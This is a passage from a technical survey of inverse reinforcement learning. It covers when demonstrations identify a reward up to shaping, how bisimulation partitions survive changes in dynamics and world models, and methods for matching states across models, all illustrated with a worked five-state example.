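The two conditions must differ enough to be useful. With β = 1 and γ = 1/4, the demonstrator stays 32% of the time in p and 22% in h, and about 160 visits to each state would make that difference twice its standard error. With γ = 0.49, the losses are 0.51 and 0.53, and the same precision would take about 85,000 visits. When the conditions differ in their dynamics, *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) measures the difference by an angle between the sets of reward changes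 that go undetected in each environment. A larger angle gives a better guarantee for the learned reward in a new environment.

Demonstrations cannot reveal some distinctions, however many demonstrators there are. Rolland and colleagues prove this for problems with a variable that the agent cannot influence, such as the weather. In the newsvendor problem, a bonus of 10 every Monday would not change any orders, because no order affects which day comes next. But the bonus could separate Mondays from other days in the original partition.

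These theorems also assume that the reward depends only on the state and action. If it may also depend on the successor state, varying the dynamics cannot reveal a potential, because shaping preserves the advantages under all dynamics. Varying the discount factor can still reveal one, because a shaping term that preserves optimal policies for one γ generally does not for another. Comparing people with different discount factors is therefore better evidence in principle, but they would need to share a reward and their discount factors would need to differ by a known amount.

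### Choosing which dynamics to observe

When demonstrations are hard to obtain, the choice of environments matters. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) considers a learner that can observe an agent in any environment it chooses. To learn a reward on d states to within ε, it needs a number of environments that grows only with log(d/ε).

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study the more realistic case of a fixed list of environments and a limited number of demonstrations. Their learner first goes through the list in turn, then repeatedly picks the environment that would be most informative about the reward. They prove that, after the first phase, the return lost by using the learned reward in any listed environment shrinks roughly in inverse proportion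 to the number of demonstrations. In an environment outside the list, further error can remain because the optimal policy may depend on parts of the reward that no listed environment reveals.

In one experiment, the learner chose among 100 random mazes with three possible goals. When it skipped the first phase, it did as well with 20 demonstrations as a learner that took the mazes in turn did with 100. It often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. If such a maze is otherwise open, the demonstrator moves at random, which shows that the reward is the same in all the cells it can reach. Constructing a bisimulation partition requires this kind of fact. But the guarantee concerns lost return, so a learned reward can be nearly perfect by that standard and still give slightly different rewards to two states that should match.

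With one environment, the learner needs a rule for choosing among the remaining rewards. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves finite-sample guarantees for a representative chosen by least squares. More data make the estimate of that representative more accurate, but they don't establish that its bisimulation partition is the same as the original reward's.

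### Assuming that reward depends only on the state

Another way to determine the potential is to restrict the possible rewards. If the reward depends only on the current state, every action in that state gives the same reward, so a demonstrator's choice between two successors reveals the difference between their values. Enough such choices link all the states and determine the value function up to a constant, and the reward follows from the value function.

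Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply this idea with neural networks. One network learns to tell a demonstrator's steps from an agent's, while the agent learns to make them harder to tell apart. Without restrictions, the first network learns the logarithm of the demonstrator's action probabilities, which is the advantage in the maximum-entropy sense. Used as a reward, this gives the advantage partition, by the same argument as for levelling with a random policy. Fu and colleagues instead give the network the form g(s) + γh(s') − h(s), so that h can absorb the shaping and leave g as the reward. They tested this on random MDPs with 16 states, where only actions taken in one state earned a reward. The version with g depending only on the state recovered that reward, while a version where g could also depend on the action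 recovered a shaped advantage.

Their proof requires the states to be linked. Two states are linked directly if some third state can lead to either in one step, and indirectly through a chain of such pairs. Cao and colleagues point out that this is not always enough. If the only action leads to every state at random, all states are linked, but the demonstrator never makes a choice. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also describes cases that meet the condition and still fail. Cao and colleagues prove that the exact condition is the one given above for two discount factors: only a constant function can have, in every state, the same expected next value for every action. With deterministic dynamics, it is enough that different actions provide the links.

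The five-state example meets this condition too, but its true reward depends on the action. A state-only reward of −1 in p, q and h, −3 in k and 0 in g still fits the Boltzmann-rational demonstrations perfectly. In p, for example, going is worth −1 and staying for one step before going is worth −1 + ½·(−1) = −3/2, so staying is still worse by 1/2. The learner would conclude that h was bisimilar to p, which is false under the true reward. Cao and colleagues give a test for whether any state-only reward fits the data, and this example would pass it. The restriction yields a unique answer, but whether that answer is right depends on the assumption that the true reward is state-only, which may not be testable from the data.

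### Finite data and unknown noise

The table assumes unlimited data and a correct model of people's mistakes. No finite sample can show that two rewards are exactly equal, so in practice the evidence in each row can at best give estimates of bisimulation distances. If each expected reward is accurate to within ε, each distance is accurate to within 2ε/(1 − γ), which is 200ε at γ = 0.99.

A learner with the wrong β still finds the right bisimulation classes, provided the true β is the same everywhere. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of methods for inferring travel preferences, notes that rescaling the reward and adjusting the noise to match leaves the behaviour unchanged. An error in β therefore rescales the inferred reward by a positive factor, which preserves the partition.

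The rows for Boltzmann-rational and maximum-entropy policies depend most on the noise model, because there the frequency of mistakes is the only evidence of how much return each mistake loses. In the example, the demonstrator goes 62% of the time in p and 82% in k. If β = 1 in both states, staying must be worse than going by 1/2 in p and 3/2 in k. But the demonstrator might be more careful in k. If β were 3 there, a difference of 1/2 would produce the same 82%, and k would be in the same block of the advantage partition as p. If β can vary between states, the data no longer determine the advantage partition, but they still determine the optimal-action partition as long as better actions are always more frequent.

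When outcomes are certain, the learner can tell from noisy comparisons of fragments which steps earn the same reward without knowing the formula for the noise, provided people split evenly only between equally good options. When outcomes are random, the learner has to average rewards, so it needs their sizes and therefore the right formula. Preferences between lotteries don't require this formula, but learning from them assumes that people maximise expected return, and Skalse and Abate note that people are often sensitive to risk. Inference from an optimal policy assumes no mistakes, so a single mistake makes a bad action look optimal.

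Evidence from differences in patience also relies on a model of how people discount the future. The theorems assume a constant factor per step, but Skalse and Abate cite extensive evidence that hyperbolic discounting, in which the factor changes with the delay, describes people better. The learner also can't simply infer the model of mistakes from the same behaviour. Skalse and Abate cite impossibility theorems by Armstrong and Mindermann, who showed in 2018 that a learner which infers preferences and mistakes together, and prefers simple explanations, always has degenerate solutions available. To tell whether a demonstrator rarely makes a mistake because it matters a lot to them or because they are careful, one would need other evidence, such as what they would pay to avoid it.

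## Whether the correspondence must survive a change in the world model

Not knowing the potential does little harm while the dynamics stay fixed, because the advantages still determine every optimal action. But the advantages depend on the dynamics. A new model may include choices that the old one did not, and the right choice may depend on information lost in merging the states.

### A new state that leads to old ones

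Suppose a better model adds a state u to the five-state example and changes nothing else. In u, go leads to p and stay leads to h, both with a reward of 0. Under the original reward, staying is worth ½·3 = 3/2 and going is worth ½·1 = 1/2, so the agent should stay.

Suppose the agent kept only the advantage partition and the advantages as rewards. Both actions in u have reward 0 and lead to the class {p,q,h}, so the agent is indifferent between them. If it happens to go, it loses 1. A bonus of 0.01 for going would make it choose wrongly every time.

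This doesn't contradict the theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell that shaping preserves optimal policies under all dynamics. The theorem requires a potential for every state and a shaping term on every transition, including new ones. With Φ = V* on the old states, the shaped reward in u is ½·1 − Φ(u) for going and ½·3 − Φ(u) for staying, so staying is better by 1 whatever Φ(u) is. These rewards depend on Φ being 1 in p and 3 in h, so the agent can no longer compute them once it has merged the two states and forgotten their potentials.

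Merging p and h is harmless if the agent solves the new model first. The advantages in u are then −1 for going and 0 for staying, and p and h still share a class. The loss occurs when the agent carries the old classes over before working out the rewards in u.

The optimal-action partition fails in u in the same way, since it also merges p with h. It fails in some cases where the advantage partition succeeds, too. Suppose that in the new model the agent's actions misfire one time in five, and it then carries out the other action and gets that action's reward. Going is still optimal in p, h and k, but their values change:

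| Reward the agent kept | p | h | k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8/9 | 26/9 | 2/3 |
| Advantages | −1/9 | −1/9 | −1/3 |
| 0 if optimal, −1 if not | −2/9 | −2/9 | −2/9 |

An agent that must choose between entering p and entering k should prefer p, because an accidental stay lowers the return more in k. The advantages give the correct gap of 2/9, but the 0/−1 reward gives no gap. Neither identifies h as the best of the three.

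The original partition handles u correctly. More generally, if a new model adds states without changing the rewards and transitions of the old ones, the old states keep their values. Old states in the same original class therefore still share a value, so the agent can evaluate any move into a class.

But even the original partition can fail when the old states' transitions change. If staying in q now leads to h for the same reward of 0, q is worth 3/2 and p is still worth 1, although the two used to be bisimilar. A change in the odds can also separate bisimilar states, such as one where an action earns 10 or 0 at even odds and one where it always earns 5. An agent can recompute the partition if it kept the reward for each transition, but not if it kept only the classes and their expected rewards.

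### Rewards learned under other dynamics

The reward for each transition is often unknown, because a learner inferred the reward from behaviour in the old environment. Skalse and colleagues prove that such a reward may provide no useful information about the new one. For any reward, any two sets of dynamics, and any choice of a target number for each state and action, some S'-redistribution of the reward under the old dynamics has an expected reward under the new dynamics that equals the target at every state and action where the transition probabilities differ.

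The proof treats each state and action separately. It assigns rewards to the possible successors so that their average equals the old expected reward under the old probabilities and the target under the new ones. These two linear equations always have a solution because two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other. In the example with 10 and 0 at even odds, if the chance of the first outcome drops to one in ten and the target is −20, rewards of 36.25 and −26.25 still average 5 under the old odds and average −20 under the new ones.

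The same construction applies to the partition. If the transition probabilities change for every state and action, we can set all the targets to zero, which merges all states in the new model, or make them all different, which separates all states. Data that cannot detect S'-redistribution, such as demonstrations or even exact knowledge of Q*, therefore do not constrain the new partition. Noisy comparisons of fragments constrain it more, because they leave only the rewards of newly possible transitions undetermined.

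Skalse and Abate measure how severe this problem can be with their standard distance between rewards, which puts each reward in least-squares form, scales it to length 1 and takes half the distance between the results, so the maximum is 1. They prove that if the dynamics differ for even one state and action, any data that do not rule out S'-redistribution are compatible with pairs of rewards whose distance under the new dynamics is arbitrarily close to 1.

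They build such a pair from a reward D whose expected value is zero everywhere under the old dynamics but which favours some policies over others under the new ones. In the five-state example, D could give a reward of 1 for moving from p to h, which is impossible in the old model. The true reward plus any multiple of D fits the old data as well as the true reward alone. If one sum uses a huge positive multiple and the other a huge negative one, the D term is much larger than the true reward in both, so after scaling to length 1 the two sums lie at nearly opposite points of a sphere.

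Their example is a grid with a slippery floor, where an agent that tries to move right is equally likely to end up to the right, above right or below right. The other directions work the same way. One reward function might give 1 for each of the three rightward outcomes, while another might give −1 for the straight one and 2 for each diagonal one. If both give the opposite values for leftward outcomes and 0 for moving straight up or down, they agree on the expected reward of every action on the slippery floor. On a dry floor, where every move succeeds, the optimal move is right under the first function and left under the second.

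Skalse and Abate say it may be surprising that the result holds even when the two sets of dynamics are nearly the same, but in that case the proof needs enormous rewards. Suppose all rewards lie in an interval of width W, and the new dynamics move at most a fraction δ of the probability for any action. Two reward functions with the same expected values under the old dynamics can differ by at most 2δW in expected value under the new ones. With W = 4 and δ = 0.01, that is 0.08. A small change in the dynamics can still split or merge classes, but it can't make the distances between states arbitrary.

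Changing the discount factor has a similar effect when rewards have been shaped. In another example, an agent can go from s₀ to s₂ directly or through s₁. Adding γX to the reward for entering s₁ and subtracting X from the reward for leaving it is a shaping change, so it doesn't affect the choice. With γ = 1/2 and X = 100, the changes are +50 and −100, which cancel once the second is discounted. If the agent later discounts by 0.6 instead, they change the detour's value by 50 − 60 = −10. This matters for world models because a finer model may use shorter time steps. If each step is half as long, the same rate of discounting requires a factor of about 0.71 per step, and any shaping term has to use that factor.

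### When reward does not depend on the successor

If reward depends only on the state and action, S'-redistribution has no effect, as Skalse and colleagues point out. The potential is then the main obstacle. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites an earlier theorem by its two authors about a learner that watches demonstrators who are rewarded for acting unpredictably. For the learned reward to give the right policy throughout a range of dynamics that allows small changes in every direction, the data must determine the reward up to a constant. Without terminal states, knowing the reward up to a constant is also enough to recover the original partition.

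In principle, two demonstrators in different environments can provide this information, but the paper gives an example where they fail in practice. The example has two states, with a true reward of 0 in the first and 1 in the second. In one environment, the agent's actions have no effect, and in the other, a single action in the first state has a tiny effect β. The rank test described earlier passes for every positive β. But both demonstrators act almost at random, so the true reward with its sign reversed explains their behaviour almost as well. In a third environment, where an agent can choose to stay in the second state, an agent trained on the reversed reward usually leaves it.

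As shown earlier, a shaping term averaged into a fixed number for each action doesn't adjust when the successor changes, so a potential can ruin transfer. Fu and colleagues state that a reward which keeps the right optimal policy under all dynamics must depend only on the state. This holds if the true reward depends only on the state and the learned reward can depend on the state and action but not the successor. If the learned reward can also depend on the successor, the claim fails because we can add any shaping term to a state-only reward and keep the same optimal policy under all dynamics.

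Requiring a reward to work under all dynamics does not determine the potential. Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards give the same preferences between all probability distributions over paths from each state exactly when they differ by shaping and positive scaling. Requiring the same preferences rules out S'-redistribution, but p could still correspond to q or h.

### Matching states without rewards

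One way to keep the potential from affecting the match is to match states without using reward. de Blanc does this for models with finitely many hidden states, in which each action moves the model from state to state and each state produces observations with certain probabilities. The method looks for two maps, one from new states to old and one from old to new, and either may send a state to several states with different probabilities.

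The maps should let each model simulate the other. Translating a state from the new model into the old one, applying an action there, and translating the result back should give nearly the same result as applying the action directly in the new model. The same should hold in the other direction, and each model should also predict the other's observations. The method measures each mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are equal and grows as one becomes a worse prediction of the other. It adjusts both maps step by step to reduce the sum of these divergences.

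De Blanc describes an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it learns that there are five positions. The search for a correspondence between the new positions and the old ones got stuck at several different solutions. The best of ten runs matched each end with the same end in the old model, matched the new second and fourth positions with the old second and third, and split the new middle position almost evenly between the old second and third. The agent's utility function therefore still assigns 1 to the right-hand end and 0 to every other position. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is too slow for large models.

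Without rewards, the largest bisimulation relation merges all states, as shown in the background section. De Blanc's method avoids this because the translated prediction has to recover the particular next state, not only its class. But states that differ only in reward are still a problem. In the five-state example, p, q, h and k have the same transitions: go leads to g and stay leads back to the same state. If they also look the same to the agent, there are 24 equally good ways to match them, even when the new model is an exact copy of the old one. Most of these matchings give h's value of 3 to another state, so the method needs observations that distinguish the four states.

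If the observations do settle the map, the choice among shaped rewards no longer affects behaviour. Suppose the map f sends each new state to one old state, and a new transition from s to s' gets the reward of the old transition from f(s) to f(s'). If two agents' old rewards differ by shaping with Φ, their new rewards differ by

γΦ(f(s')) − Φ(f(s)).

This is again a shaping term, with the potential Φ(f(s)), so the two agents agree on the optimal actions in the new model whatever its dynamics. For probabilistic maps, we can average the rewards and potentials in the same way. The argument requires both agents' rewards to be defined for every transition between old states, including those that were impossible in the old model, and to differ by the same shaping term on all of them.

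### Matching states by reward and transitions

The metric of Tao and colleagues uses rewards, so it can distinguish states that look alike. It has the same equation as the ordinary bisimulation metric, except that one state comes from the old model and the other from the new one, each with its own rewards and transition probabilities. The distance between two states is at least the difference in their optimal values, as it is within a single model. The metric also satisfies a triangle inequality across three models, so if an agent changes its model twice, the distance from the first model to the third is at most the sum of the distances for the two changes.

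For the kind of policy transfer described in the background section, let D be the largest distance between a new state and its match, and let L be the most that the policy loses anywhere in the old model. Tao and colleagues prove that the agent loses at most

2D/(1 − γ) + (1 + γ)L/(1 − γ)

in the new model. Matching each new state with the nearest old one minimises D.

They tested the bound on random MDPs with 20 states and five actions, running 100 trials for each of nine discount factors. The actual loss never exceeded the bound, whereas an earlier measure of the distance between MDPs sometimes fell below the loss. But the bound can be very loose. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than 10, so the bound is informative only if D is below 0.5. If the two models have the same states and rewards and their transition probabilities differ by at most 1%, the general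 estimate guarantees only that each state is within 0.9 of its counterpart in the other model. Their sample-size formula gives about 6 million samples per state and action for estimating distances in a 20-state model to within 1 with 95% confidence.

Because the metric uses rewards, the potential can change which old state matches a new one. Suppose the old model contains states q, h, k and g, and a new model adds p. One agent uses the original reward, and the other uses the shaped reward with Φ(q) = 1 and Φ(h) = 2. The two agents rank all policies in the old model alike. The second agent has no potential for p, so it uses zero, and both agents assign p rewards of 1 for going and 0 for staying. For the first agent, p is at distance 0 from q, which has the same rewards. For the second agent, q has rewards of 0 and −1/2, and p is at distance 0 from h instead.

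The mismatch can lead to a bad choice. Suppose the new model also contains a state where one action leads to p for a reward of 0 and another leads to g for a reward of 3/4. Entering p is worth only ½·1 = 1/2, so the agent should choose g. The first agent treats p as q and correctly chooses g. The second agent treats p as h, so it counts a shaping bonus of ½·2 = 1 for entering, plus half of h's shaped value of 1. It values the move at 3/2, chooses p and loses 1/4.

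The second agent could check the match for consistency only if it had a record of its potential. Matching p with h would give p a potential of 2, but their rewards agree only if p's potential is 0. Matching p with q would give p a potential of 1, which changes p's rewards to 0 and −1/2, the same as q's. So the consistent match is p with q, which is also the match that the original reward gives.

If we want only to transfer a policy, being free to choose the potential can help. Shaping doesn't change how much a policy loses, so the bound of Tao and colleagues holds for every choice of potentials in the two models, and we can use the choice that gives the smallest bound. Suppose the old model contains only p and g, and the new one contains only h and g. Copying the policy from p to h loses nothing. Under the original rewards, h is at distance 2 from p, and with γ = 1/2 the bound is 8. If we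 level the rewards in each model with the random policy, the distance and the bound are both 0.

### What can still carry over

We can't determine the better action in u from optimal behaviour in the old states alone. The recipe for optimality-preserving transformations lets us give p and h any values without changing the optimal actions in those states, so either action in u could be better. The policy similarity metric can compare environments, but only once we know an optimal policy in both. If the new model only adds states, the old policy remains optimal in the old ones.

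Someone who uses the reward as given can recompute the partition for any new model, provided the reward is defined for every transition that has become possible. This is the most direct solution, and it gives correct values in the original units. However, it requires the most evidence, because demonstrations determine neither the potential nor how the reward is spread over successors.

The standard form also needs V*, which the agent can store as a separate label on each old state while keeping the advantage partition for its policy. States p and h then share one entry in the policy but have labels of 1 and 3, which is enough to choose correctly in u. The labels can come from a few extra judgements. For example, the agent can infer from the operator's earlier choice between starting in h and starting in p that their labels differ by 2, so staying in u is better by 1.

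The labels are still useful after the dynamics change, even though they are no longer the states' true values, because any fixed function of the states can serve as a potential. In the example with misfiring actions, adding the old labels of 1, 3 and 1 to the values in the row for advantages gives the correct new values of 8/9, 26/9 and 2/3. When an action leads somewhere new, the agent also has to correct its stored advantage. If reward doesn't depend on the successor, the agent adds γ times the difference between the new successor's label and the old one's. For example, if staying in q now leads to h instead of back to q, the stored −1/2 becomes −1/2 + ½·(3 − 1) = 1/2, so staying is now better than going.

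Fu and colleagues call the advantage a "heavily *entangled*" reward, and in their experiments an agent trained on it sometimes merely imitated the demonstrator after the environment changed. Their two-part network, described earlier, can learn the labels alongside the reward. They prove that its potential term recovers the optimal value function up to a constant when the dynamics are deterministic and the true reward depends only on the state. Outside those conditions, the network may separate reward from potential incorrectly, and the labels would then carry that error into the new model.
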